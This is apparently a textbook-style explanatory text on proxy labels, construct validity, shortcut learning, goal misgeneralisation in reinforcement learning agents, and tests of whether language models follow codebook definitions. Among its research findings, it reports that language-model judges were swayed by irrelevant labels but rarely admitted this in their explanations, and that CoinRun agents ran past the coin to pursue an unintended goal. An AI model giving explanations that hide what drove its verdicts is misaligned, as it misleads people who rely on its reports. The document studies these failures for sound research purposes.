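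Changing the label achieved part of this. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on different labels, then looked at the patients each model scored in the top 3 percent in data they had set aside. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of this group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat less accurate at predicting cost, and its top group accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending instead of 16.5 percent.

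The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers to combine predictions of cost and chronic conditions, which cut one measure of bias by 86 percent. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports a reduction of 84 percent.

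Regulators and researchers have since paid more attention to the choice of label. In 2020 Congress asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race and ethnicity in health-care algorithms, as *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts. The resulting review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, found 58 relevant studies, 41 of which dealt only with ways to reduce disparities. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has users check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that used the records of 1,024 patients to pick the least biased of three candidate labels in the cost case. This work helps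 a hospital that already has a better label in its records, but one with only cost data must first find other evidence of need.

### Testing whether a measure fits its concept

Psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists, because nobody can observe intelligence or depression directly. They call such a concept a *construct*, and the procedure that turns it into a number its *operationalisation*. Health need is a construct, and next year's medical spending is one operationalisation of it. In 2021 Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this vocabulary to computer systems, arguing that many harms blamed on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. They also treated fairness as a construct that statistical formulas capture imperfectly. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists similar examples, including job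 performance paired with supervisors' reviews, and creditworthiness paired with loan default.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Researchers build a case for it from several kinds of evidence. Applied to the hospital's use of cost, four common tests give mixed results:

| Test | What researchers check | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
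| Content | Whether the measure covers every part of the concept | Poor, because untreated illness costs little |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with independent measures of the same concept | Good, because sicker patients cost more on average |
| Discriminant | Whether it is distinct from things it shouldn't measure | Poor, because it also varies with access to care |
| Predictive | Whether it predicts what the concept should lead to | Fairly good, because high scorers have more illness and more emergency care later |

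Cost does well on the two tests that need only an overall correlation. But a measure can correlate strongly with a concept overall and still be inaccurate for one group, so discriminant evidence matters most here, and researchers seldom provide it. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 influential papers that measure abstract social concepts, such as bias, from text. One paper fully established convergent validity, one established predictive validity, and none fully established discriminant validity.

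Many such measures rely on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. A researcher might score a scientific paper's novelty by how far its embedding is from those of earlier papers. But the distance also grows if the paper merely uses the jargon of another subfield.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend two checks. The first is to measure how much of the score can be predicted from unwanted features such as topic, length and style. The second is to test for *incremental validity*, which means checking whether the score improves the prediction of independent human labels once those features are known. For the hospital, the second check would show whether the risk score still helped to predict illness among patients with equal access to care.

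Li and colleagues tried both checks on a score for gratitude in short comments. Topic features explained 78 percent of the variation in the score, which suggests that it might mostly reflect topic. But adding the score to the unwanted features raised the AUC from 0.966 to 0.983. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen grateful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen comment that isn't grateful, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 78 percent is hard to interpret because the topic features were derived from the words in the comments, and "thanks" is both a topic word and strong evidence of gratitude. A discriminant test works only if the researcher can separate the unwanted features from the concept.

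### A statistical test of discriminant validity

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) formalizes the discriminant test. The analyst names one or more *permissible* proxies, reasonable stand-ins for the concept, and an *impermissible* one, which the score shouldn't track. The score may correlate somewhat with the impermissible proxy, but it passes only if it predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one.

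Suppose there are three permissible proxies. The analyst first takes cases not used in training and, for each of the four outcomes, fits a separate curve that converts the score into a probability of that outcome. This step matters because a score built to predict grades may contain information about race even if it is on the wrong scale for predicting it.

She then calculates how badly the score predicts each outcome for each person in a fresh set of cases. She can use the same logarithmic loss that trained the spam filter. She ranks each person's four losses from 1 for the best-predicted outcome to 4 for the worst. If the score predicted all four outcomes equally well, the impermissible proxy would have an average rank of 2.5.

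Finally, she shuffles the four losses within each person many times and records the average rank after each shuffle. If the real average is higher than at least 95 percent of the shuffled averages, she concludes that the score predicts the permissible outcomes better. Any other result is inconclusive, because the score may be tracking the wrong thing or there may be too little data. Analysts who test several models or several impermissible proxies have to use a stricter threshold.

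Coston applied the test to data on American law students. The model used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 percent of the students. It failed the test for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent. Its AUC was 0.89 for telling white from non-white students and only 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained on.

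A second model, trained to make its scores uninformative about race, also failed, although the correlation between score and race had fallen from 0.39 to 0.10. Coston takes this as evidence that such training didn't solve the problem. But the model could also have failed because 93 percent of the students in these data were white. After the first step, a score that carried no information would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white, and the loss for each white student would be −ln 0.93, or 0.07. The same score would give every student a 50 percent chance of above-median grades, with a loss of 0.69. Race would appear better predicted than grades for 93 percent of the students, so the score would fail.

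Fitting separate curves therefore doesn't remove the effect of how common each outcome is. The first model's result is still worrying, because the AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. The second model's failure may be due more to the make-up of the data than to the model.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score failed the test for age and narrowly failed it for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Its AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. Even a clear pass wouldn't have shown that COMPAS measures offending, because many crimes go undetected and police arrest members of some groups more readily than others. The test assumes that the permissible proxies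 are closer to the concept than the impermissible one is, and the analyst has to justify that assumption separately.

### Validating on the same proxy

The usual test on held-back cases can't expose a systematic distortion in the labels, because the held-back labels have it too. A model that reproduces the distortion therefore scores better than one that avoids it. In Obermeyer and colleagues' experiments, the cost model was better than the chronic-conditions model at finding expensive patients. A hospital that compared the two on how well they predicted cost would have bought the more biased one. The Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to measure accuracy when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including the one in the study.

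*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, a perfect result on the proxy guarantees nothing about the target. The paper is about filters for malicious text, but the proof applies to any score. In the population used in the proof, the score has an AUC of 1 for the proxy, but its AUC for the target can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how the target and proxy are related.

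Ten patients are enough to illustrate this. Suppose a score ranks them from 1 to 10 and the top five turn out to be the five most expensive, so the AUC for cost is 1. Five of the ten are seriously ill, three in the expensive half and two in the cheap half. That gives 25 pairs made up of one ill patient and one well patient:

- In 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, the ill patient is in the expensive half and the well one in the cheap half, so the score ranks them correctly.
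- In 2 × 2 = 4 pairs it is the other way round, and the score ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 12 pairs both patients are in the same half. If the score does no better than chance there, it gets about 6 right.

The AUC for illness is then (9 + 6)/25 = 0.6. If all five ill patients were in the lower-cost half, the score would rank every well patient above every ill one, so its AUC for illness would be 0, though its AUC for cost would still be 1.

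Xiao also shows that the two AUCs differ by at most ε₊ + ε₋. Here ε₊ is the largest difference, over all possible sets of scores, between the share of ill patients and the share of expensive patients whose scores fall in the set, and ε₋ is the same quantity for well patients and cheap ones. In the example, the top half contains all the expensive patients and 60 percent of the ill ones, so ε₊ is 0.4. The value of ε₋ is also 0.4, so the bound is 0.8, while the actual difference is 0.4. Calculating the bound requires records of both cost and illness for at least a sample of patients, and with such a sample the hospital could also estimate the AUC for illness directly.

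Agreement between score and proxy is even less informative when both are based on the same evidence. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, describe a score meant to detect when one language model refuses a request and another doesn't. The score compares the first 50 characters of the two answers. Its AUC was 0.985 against a keyword rule applied to the same 50 characters, but only 0.592 against judgments of the complete answers. When a user asked how to steal a car, both models refused, but one began with a plain refusal and the other with a stock phrase about its thinking process. The score and the keyword rule both counted the different openings as a disagreement.

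Weon and Kang caution that this result depends on contested judgments of what counts as a refusal. They found the same pattern in a more controlled experiment on whether answers to questions were correct. When the score and the proxy both used the first 50 characters, the AUC was 0.184 higher for the proxy than for correctness. With 120 or more characters, the gap was at most 0.045.

Weon and Kang's additional test applies the proxy rule only to the part of the text that the score hasn't used. If the agreement disappears, the shared text probably produced it. If some agreement remains, the score may still fail to measure the concept, because the opening of an answer helps to predict its later wording. In the experiment on correctness, the 50-character score predicted whether the expected answer would appear later in the text with an AUC of 0.634, but it was no better than chance at predicting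 whether the answer was correct. The test also needs the complete texts, which researchers often don't release. Only three of the eleven outside cases they examined could be tested this way.

### When a biased proxy may still be the best option

A hospital with 100 places in a programme still has to choose who gets them if it rejects a flawed score. The alternatives are usually doctors' judgment, a simple eligibility rule or a waiting list, and these have biases too. Guerdan and colleagues cite a long line of research showing that statistical formulas can outperform experts at many prediction tasks. A formula also applies the same criterion to everyone, so an auditor can measure its bias and sometimes correct it.

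Obermeyer and colleagues' data give this argument some support. The patients who enrolled made up 1.3 percent of the sample but had 3.3 percent of its active chronic conditions. Patients selected by the cost score and doctors together therefore had about two and a half times as many of these conditions as the same number of patients chosen at random would have had.

The doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band at the same rates. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent. These figures don't show how the doctors would have chosen without the score, because they mainly saw patients referred to them because of their scores. The hospital also had the records to train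 on illness instead of cost, which weakens the case for keeping the cost label.

Accuracy figures can't settle whether a biased proxy beats the alternative, because that depends on decisions and their results. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, recommend comparing a tool with what the organisation would do without it. The evidence they review is mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, although the trial tested the predictions and the advising together. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out suggested little or no benefit. New Jersey's pretrial detention fell by 67 percent after the state introduced risk scores, but the effect of such scores is hard to separate from that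 of wider reforms.

The most convincing evidence for the hospital would be a trial that randomly assigned clinics to select patients by doctors' judgment alone, by the cost score or by a score trained on chronic conditions. The researchers would compare patients' health across the three groups of clinics, separately for Black and white patients, and include patients the programme didn't select. They couldn't use total spending to measure success because, as Guerdan and colleagues point out, a treatment programme can improve patients' health while raising their medical costs.

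## How can an accurate classifier be using the wrong criterion?

The hospital's cost score went wrong because its labels recorded spending instead of illness. A classifier can also learn the wrong rule when every label is right. Suppose a park service wants to tell wolves from huskies and has 100 photographs of each. In 95 of the wolf pictures the animal stands on snow, and in 95 of the husky pictures it doesn't. The rule "it's a wolf if there is snow" gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95 percent. If the engineers test the rule on pictures held back at random, it will still score about 95 percent, because those pictures come from the same collection.

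The accuracy of the snow rule is the share of cases in which a wolf is on snow or a husky is off it. Where background and animal are unrelated, this share is 50 percent. If every case is a husky pulling a sled through snow, it is zero.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trace many failures of modern machine learning to rules like this, which they call shortcuts. They suggest that animals and students take shortcuts too. For instance, a student who memorises the answers to old exam papers can get a good mark without understanding the subject.

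### Why training settles on the snow

Training can lead a network to rely on snow even though the animal's shape predicts the label better. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises the usual explanation, that networks tend to learn the easiest features that give the right answers.

A filter like the one for spam, with just two inputs, shows how this happens. The snow input is 1 if there is snow and −1 if there isn't. The shape input is 0.1 for a wolf's muzzle and ears and −0.1 for a husky's, because the difference is faint. The label y is 1 for a wolf. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every picture. Averaged over the 200 pictures, the first update raises

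the snow weight by η × 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45η, and
the shape weight by η × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05η.

When the weights are multiplied by the inputs, snow now shifts the score by 0.45η and shape by only 0.005η. The filter therefore classifies every picture by whether it contains snow, and is already right 95 percent of the time. The ten exceptions keep shifting the weights towards shape, but slowly. If η is 1, shape needs about 2,400 updates to outweigh snow before the filter gets the exceptions right. Without the exceptions, the filter would go on classifying by snow however long it was trained.

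### Birds on the wrong background

A large network can also get the exceptions right by memorising them. To show this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a set of pictures called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water or forest backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds were on water and 95 percent of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, which let them measure accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background.

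After one pass through the training pictures, an ordinary network averaged 93.8 percent accuracy on the test pictures but only 6.7 percent in its worst group. After 300 passes, it classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions, and its test accuracy was 97.3 percent on average and 60.0 percent in the worst group. These averages weight each group by its share of the training set, so they are roughly what a company would measure on pictures held back at random. The drop from 100 percent in training to 60 percent in testing on the same kind of picture suggests that the network had memorised many of the exceptions without learning what distinguishes the birds.

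Sagawa and colleagues then trained the network to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average loss. This raised the worst group's accuracy to 76.9 percent. Also stopping training early, before the network could fit every picture perfectly, raised it to 86.0 percent, although average accuracy fell to 93.2 percent.

The method requires someone to suspect the shortcut and sort the training pictures accordingly, but a rough guess can be enough. In a set of celebrity portraits, dark hair was correlated with being male, and an ordinarily trained network recognised blond hair poorly in men. Its accuracy in the worst group was 37.8 percent. The method raised this to 86.7 percent when the portraits were sorted by sex and hair colour, and still raised it to 78.9 percent when they were sorted by whether the person wore lipstick and by four irrelevant attributes.

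Researchers have since tested many other remedies on Waterbirds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) lists one with 88.9 percent accuracy in the worst group and 92.9 percent on average. But such results may not carry over to other pictures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest group and found that most remedies became noticeably less accurate there.

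Models that have never seen the Waterbirds training set also depend on the background. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with captions from the internet. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) gives these accuracies for one version of it:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 88.5% | 34.6% |
| Waterbirds | 59.0% | 94.4% |

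This version called most landbirds waterbirds when they were shown on water, presumably because captioned photographs contain the same correlation. The results depend heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports overall accuracies from 81.4 to 95.1 percent for models of this type on two versions of Waterbirds.

*SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text, and found significant performance gaps between backgrounds in all of them. It cautions that some of the errors may occur because the pasted birds look unnatural, not because of the background. Other tests therefore use more realistic changes. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) edits photographs to separate objects that usually appear together, then measures how much models rely on the usual pairing to decide what is in the picture.

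### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built the wolf and husky classifier to detect snow, though popular accounts often present it as an accident that engineers discovered too late. For *Why Should I Trust You?*, they chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the resulting classifier labelled a picture "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Because the training photographs were chosen to produce a snow detector, the experiment tests whether people would notice one, not how often ordinary training produces them.

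Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, but the classifier had misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and twelve mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using.

The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a program that varies parts of an input and highlights those that most affect the classifier's output. This time only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment had no control group, so some students may have just looked harder the second time. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later study of the same task, in which a control group saw highlighting unrelated to the classifier. People who saw real explanations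 did better than the control group with every explanation method the study tried.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe an unplanned shortcut in a classifier trained to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one. It was right on 94.0 percent of held-back posts but only 57.3 percent of a new collection of web pages about the same two subjects, not much better than chance. The posts contained authors' names and header information that identified the newsgroup but had nothing to do with religion. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such clues, was right on only 88.6 percent of held-back posts but 69.0 percent of the web pages. Someone choosing between the two by their accuracy on held-back posts would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues add that many researchers had published classifiers for this task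 without noticing the problem.

### Equal test scores, different rules

In the examples so far, the training data made one shortcut easier to learn than the intended concept. Sometimes several rules are about equally easy to learn, and chance determines which one a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-back data.

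Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Suppose each ill person infects β others per day at first and stays ill for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two forecasts agree for weeks, but the standard equations then give a peak at which 30 percent of the population is ill if D is 10, and less than 5 percent if D is 2.

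D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number used to generate the random choices in training. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

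The networks' answers also differed more on unfamiliar pictures. Two of the networks gave different answers for 25 percent of ordinary photographs of certain objects, and for 51 percent of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings and positions.

Systems designed for real use had the same problem. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease had similar accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy varied significantly more on images from a type of camera that wasn't in the training set. The evidence was weaker for ten classifiers of skin conditions. Their accuracy on one skin type seemed to vary more than chance would explain, but D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

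They also trained 100 language models to score how similar two sentences are. The scores' correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. But some models scored "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and treated other professions similarly. The correlation between this tendency and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seed.

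High test scores are still a poor guide to how medical models reach their answers. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that leading models with high scores on medical benchmarks often failed after small changes, such as reordering the answer choices. On some benchmarks, but not others, the models appeared to have learned associations between pictures and answers.

### An agent that runs past the coin

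A system that acts can learn the wrong goal in the same way. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a common test. The character starts at the far left of a level full of obstacles, and the agent receives a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right.

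In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. During training, getting the coin and going right always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

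To test whether the agent had instead learned to go to the wall at the end, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials. But the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest value just before the wall. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different shortcuts, even though they were trained together.

In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agent collected every key before it opened the last chests, although it needed only half the keys.

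A test score alone can hide the use of a wrong criterion. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that an ordinary agent playing the game *CoinRun* collected the coin in 59.13 percent of levels with randomly placed coins. A simple program that always moved right collected it in 55.50 percent, because the coin was often in its path.

More varied training can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. On Waterbirds, however, having exceptions in 5 percent of the pictures wasn't enough. One likely reason is that the game can generate as many levels as the designers want, which makes the exceptions hard to memorise, whereas the smallest group in Waterbirds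 had only 56 pictures.

If exceptions are very rare, ordinary training barely penalises the wrong goal. If the coin is elsewhere in one level out of 10,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.01 percent of the possible reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore recommends training on levels where the agent's *regret* is greatest, meaning the gap between the reward it got and the most it could have got. Running past the coin produces a large regret, so levels with the coin elsewhere would come up often. The paper proves that an idealised version of this method prevents the failure. The method still needs some levels in which the two goals differ, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

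### Was there a correct generalisation?

The word "misgeneralisation" implies that there was a right way to generalise, which is doubtful in one experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Langosco and colleagues call this a mistake only if the designers wanted lines rather than gems, and nothing in the training indicated which they wanted.

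In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) generalizes the objection. He thinks the term has confused people because "correct generalization isn't a well-defined concept". He mentions this only briefly, in an essay about how AI safety researchers communicate with other researchers, but philosophers have long known about the underlying problem.

Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined something as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two rules predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

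Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" makes the word seem artificial only because we start with "green" and "blue". If "bleen" is defined by swapping green and blue in the definition of "grue", someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards. His solution was that people are justified in projecting "green" into the future because they have a long record of predicting successfully with it. A newly trained network has no such record unless its design or earlier training supplies something similar.

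Ngo is right that the training data alone don't determine the correct generalisation. Some generalisations can still be better than others, because the designers may have an intention that the data don't capture. They clearly do in CoinRun, where the game rewards getting the coin wherever it is, so an agent that runs past it fails by the designers' own standard. In the maze with the gem, the designers might have to decide for the first time what they want, like the person who asked Wittgenstein to teach the children a game without ever having thought about dice.

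Either way, the missing information must come from outside the original training data. Armstrong and colleagues' method finds two possible goals that both fit the training levels but differ on new ones, then asks a person to choose between two pictures that illustrate them. With this single answer, their agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 65.42 percent when it pursued both goals at once without asking. The company that developed the algorithm owns it, which makes the result harder for others to check.

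*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training. It compares agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. The paper does not address which goal is correct, but designers would need such predictions whichever goal they chose.

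### When a shortcut is good enough

A shortcut does no harm if the correlation behind it holds wherever people use the classifier. Suppose a second classifier identifies wolves by their shape and is right 90 percent of the time on any background. The snow rule is still the better choice if background and animal match in more than 90 percent of cases. If the park service only wants to sort more pictures from the same collection, it should use the snow rule.

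The park service therefore has to know why the correlation exists and whether the reason will still apply. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. This worked on the hospital's old photographs, but it wouldn't work on patients no doctor had seen yet, because their spots wouldn't be marked.

To find out whether a classifier uses a shortcut, engineers can test it on counterexamples, such as wolves on grass and huskies on snow. They can also score each combination of animal and background separately. The snow rule gets 100 percent in two of the four groups and zero in the other two, while a rule based on shape should do about equally well in all four. A random test set of 200 pictures would contain only about five wolves off snow and five huskies on it, so the engineers should collect more of these.

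Changing the background gives more direct evidence. If the engineers put the same wolf on grass and the answer changes to "husky", the background must have caused the change, provided that the editing left no other traces. Software can now do much of this work. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) used 287 pictures, which one person labelled by hand in a little over four hours, to train a program that separates birds from backgrounds throughout the Waterbirds training set. *MVI-Bench* (2025) similarly pairs normal pictures with misleading ones. It argues that most tests of models that answer questions about pictures check only whether the answer is right, not whether it is based on what the picture shows.

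Asking a language model for its reasons is a poor substitute for these tests. Marioriyad (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models judge the quality of texts and added irrelevant labels, such as "new" or "written by an expert". Several kinds of label strongly affected the verdicts but rarely or never appeared in the models' written explanations.

All these tests require someone to suspect the snow first. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes finding unsuspected correlations in models of pictures and text as an unsolved problem, since nobody has a list of them in advance. One partial solution is to train several networks with different random seeds and examine the cases on which they disagree. This can reveal a shortcut that only some of the networks use, but it can't expose a mistake they all share, and neither can comparing the votes of rules of thumb.

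## Do language models apply the definitions they are given?

Unlike the spam filter, a large language model can take the company's policy in its prompt, along with a message and the question of whether it is spam. The company can then change a sentence of the policy, rerun the same messages and count how many answers change. If none do, a more careful definition won't help.

Political scientists have run many such tests because they already had detailed written definitions and thousands of texts that people had classified using those definitions.

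### Codebooks and two kinds of error

A *codebook* defines a set of categories and gives rules for borderline cases, so that different people sort the same texts in the same way. Two codebooks can define the same word differently. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares how four codebooks define a protest. They are the codebooks for ACE, a collection of labelled texts for language research; ACLED, a worldwide database of conflict and protest; CAMEO, a scheme for coding political news by computer; and CCC, a count of crowds in the United States.

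| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence by protesters | Included | Excluded | Separate subclass | Included |
| A lone protester | Excluded | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Labour strikes | Included | Excluded | Separate subclass | Not recorded |
| Online protests | Probably excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned | Included |

A report of angry young people smashing shop windows can therefore count as a protest under one codebook but not another. None of the four codebooks is more accurate than the others, because they serve different purposes.

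Halterman and Keith distinguish two kinds of error. In a *conceptualisation error*, the codebook leaves out something that matters to what the researcher wants to measure, so the definition's answer, d, differs from the intended concept's answer, c. In an *operationalisation error*, a person or a model misapplies the codebook, so the classifier's answer, h, differs from d.

Language models make a missing definition easier to overlook. A human coder given only the word "protest" will soon ask whether strikes count, but a model returns a plausible answer for every article. Halterman and Keith cite several studies that left definitions out of their prompts, including one that mostly omitted them across 25 standard tasks.

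### Why a more accurate model doesn't repair the definition

Halterman and Keith's central claim is that better models reduce only operationalisation error. To support it, they simulated a researcher who wants to know how peaceful protests affect the vote against a government. A peaceful protest raises that vote by 1 unit, and a violent event lowers it by 5. The complete codebook excludes violence by protesters, while the incomplete one doesn't mention it.

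Their settings produce, for every 1,000 news reports, about 144 peaceful protests, 50 violent events and 806 reports of neither. With the complete codebook, coders mark the 144. These average 1 unit above the baseline, and the other 856 average 0.29 below it because they include the violent events, so protests appear to raise the outcome by about 1.3. With the incomplete codebook, coders mark 194 reports, whose average is

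(144 × 1 − 50 × 5) / 194 = −0.55.

The remaining 806 are at the baseline, so the researcher concludes that protests cost the opposition votes.

Statistical correction doesn't fix an incomplete codebook either. The usual methods compare the model's labels with expert labels on a small sample and subtract the average error. Suppose a researcher wants to know only what share of reports describe a protest, and the model gets a random tenth of them wrong. With the complete codebook, the model marks 21.6 percent of reports instead of 14.4, and the correction subtracts the excess of 7.2 points to give the right answer. But experts who follow the incomplete codebook mark 19.4 percent, so the correction moves the estimate to 19.4. A perfect model using the incomplete codebook would also give 19.4. In the simulation, more accurate models made the estimates less variable but left them centred on the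 wrong value.

But the change of sign in the voting example depends on an odd feature of the simulation. Coders with the incomplete codebook count every violent event as a protest, even if it fails other conditions, such as the minimum number of people. If they counted only the violent events that met all the other conditions, about 8 of the 50, the apparent effect would be 0.95 instead of 1.3. The estimate would still be biased, but the researcher would reach much the same conclusion. The harm done by a gap in a definition depends on how many cases fall into it and how much they differ from the rest.

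No codebook can cover every case, so Halterman and Keith suggest two standards for judging whether one is complete enough. The codebook should address every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts who use it independently should agree almost perfectly. The second standard is easier to check, but it can mislead. Two experts may agree on which events are riots only because they share an assumption that neither has written down.

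Adding detail also has a drawback, since language models perform less well on long prompts. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* therefore treats the length of a policy as a choice for the writer.

### Separating the definition from the name

Even when the codebook is complete, a model that gives the right answer may have applied the definition or relied on the category's name alone. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't show which, because the name and the definition normally lead to the same answer.

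Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, proposed several tests of whether a model applies the definitions it is given or relies on the category names. One replaces the names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1", so that only the definitions carry information. Another attaches each name to a different category's definition. Both changes lowered the scores of the two models they tried, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both models could still match a definition copied word for word from the codebook to its category, so they weren't simply failing to find the text.

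*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) applied similar tests to a harder task. It asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters what one named party did to another in each of 1,033 news passages. The codebook has 15 categories with fine distinctions between them. For example, announcing a hunger strike against the security forces is "threaten", carrying it out is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield".

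He and colleagues first compared three prompts: one with only the category names, one that added short definitions, and an "enriched" one that also included examples and rules for categories that are easy to confuse. One such rule was that promised aid counts as "agreement" and delivered aid as "aid". Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones, rose from 0.457 with names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with the enriched prompt.

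They then reversed the order of the codebook's entries for a subset of 312 passages. The categories still meant the same thing, yet 21.2 percent of the answers changed with the enriched prompt and 25.5 percent with the short definitions. Accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes. With the enriched prompt, it was 61.9 percent before the reversal and 62.5 percent after, because almost as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

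The definitions did affect the scores. With uninformative names and short definitions, the models still scored 0.566 on a version of F1 that gives common categories more weight. They scored 0.152 when the prompt contained labelled examples but no definitions. When He and colleagues attached the familiar names to the wrong definitions, the score fell to 0.105 with short definitions and 0.081 with enriched ones. But those prompts still used some of the original names in their original senses, so contradictory instructions may explain part of the failure.

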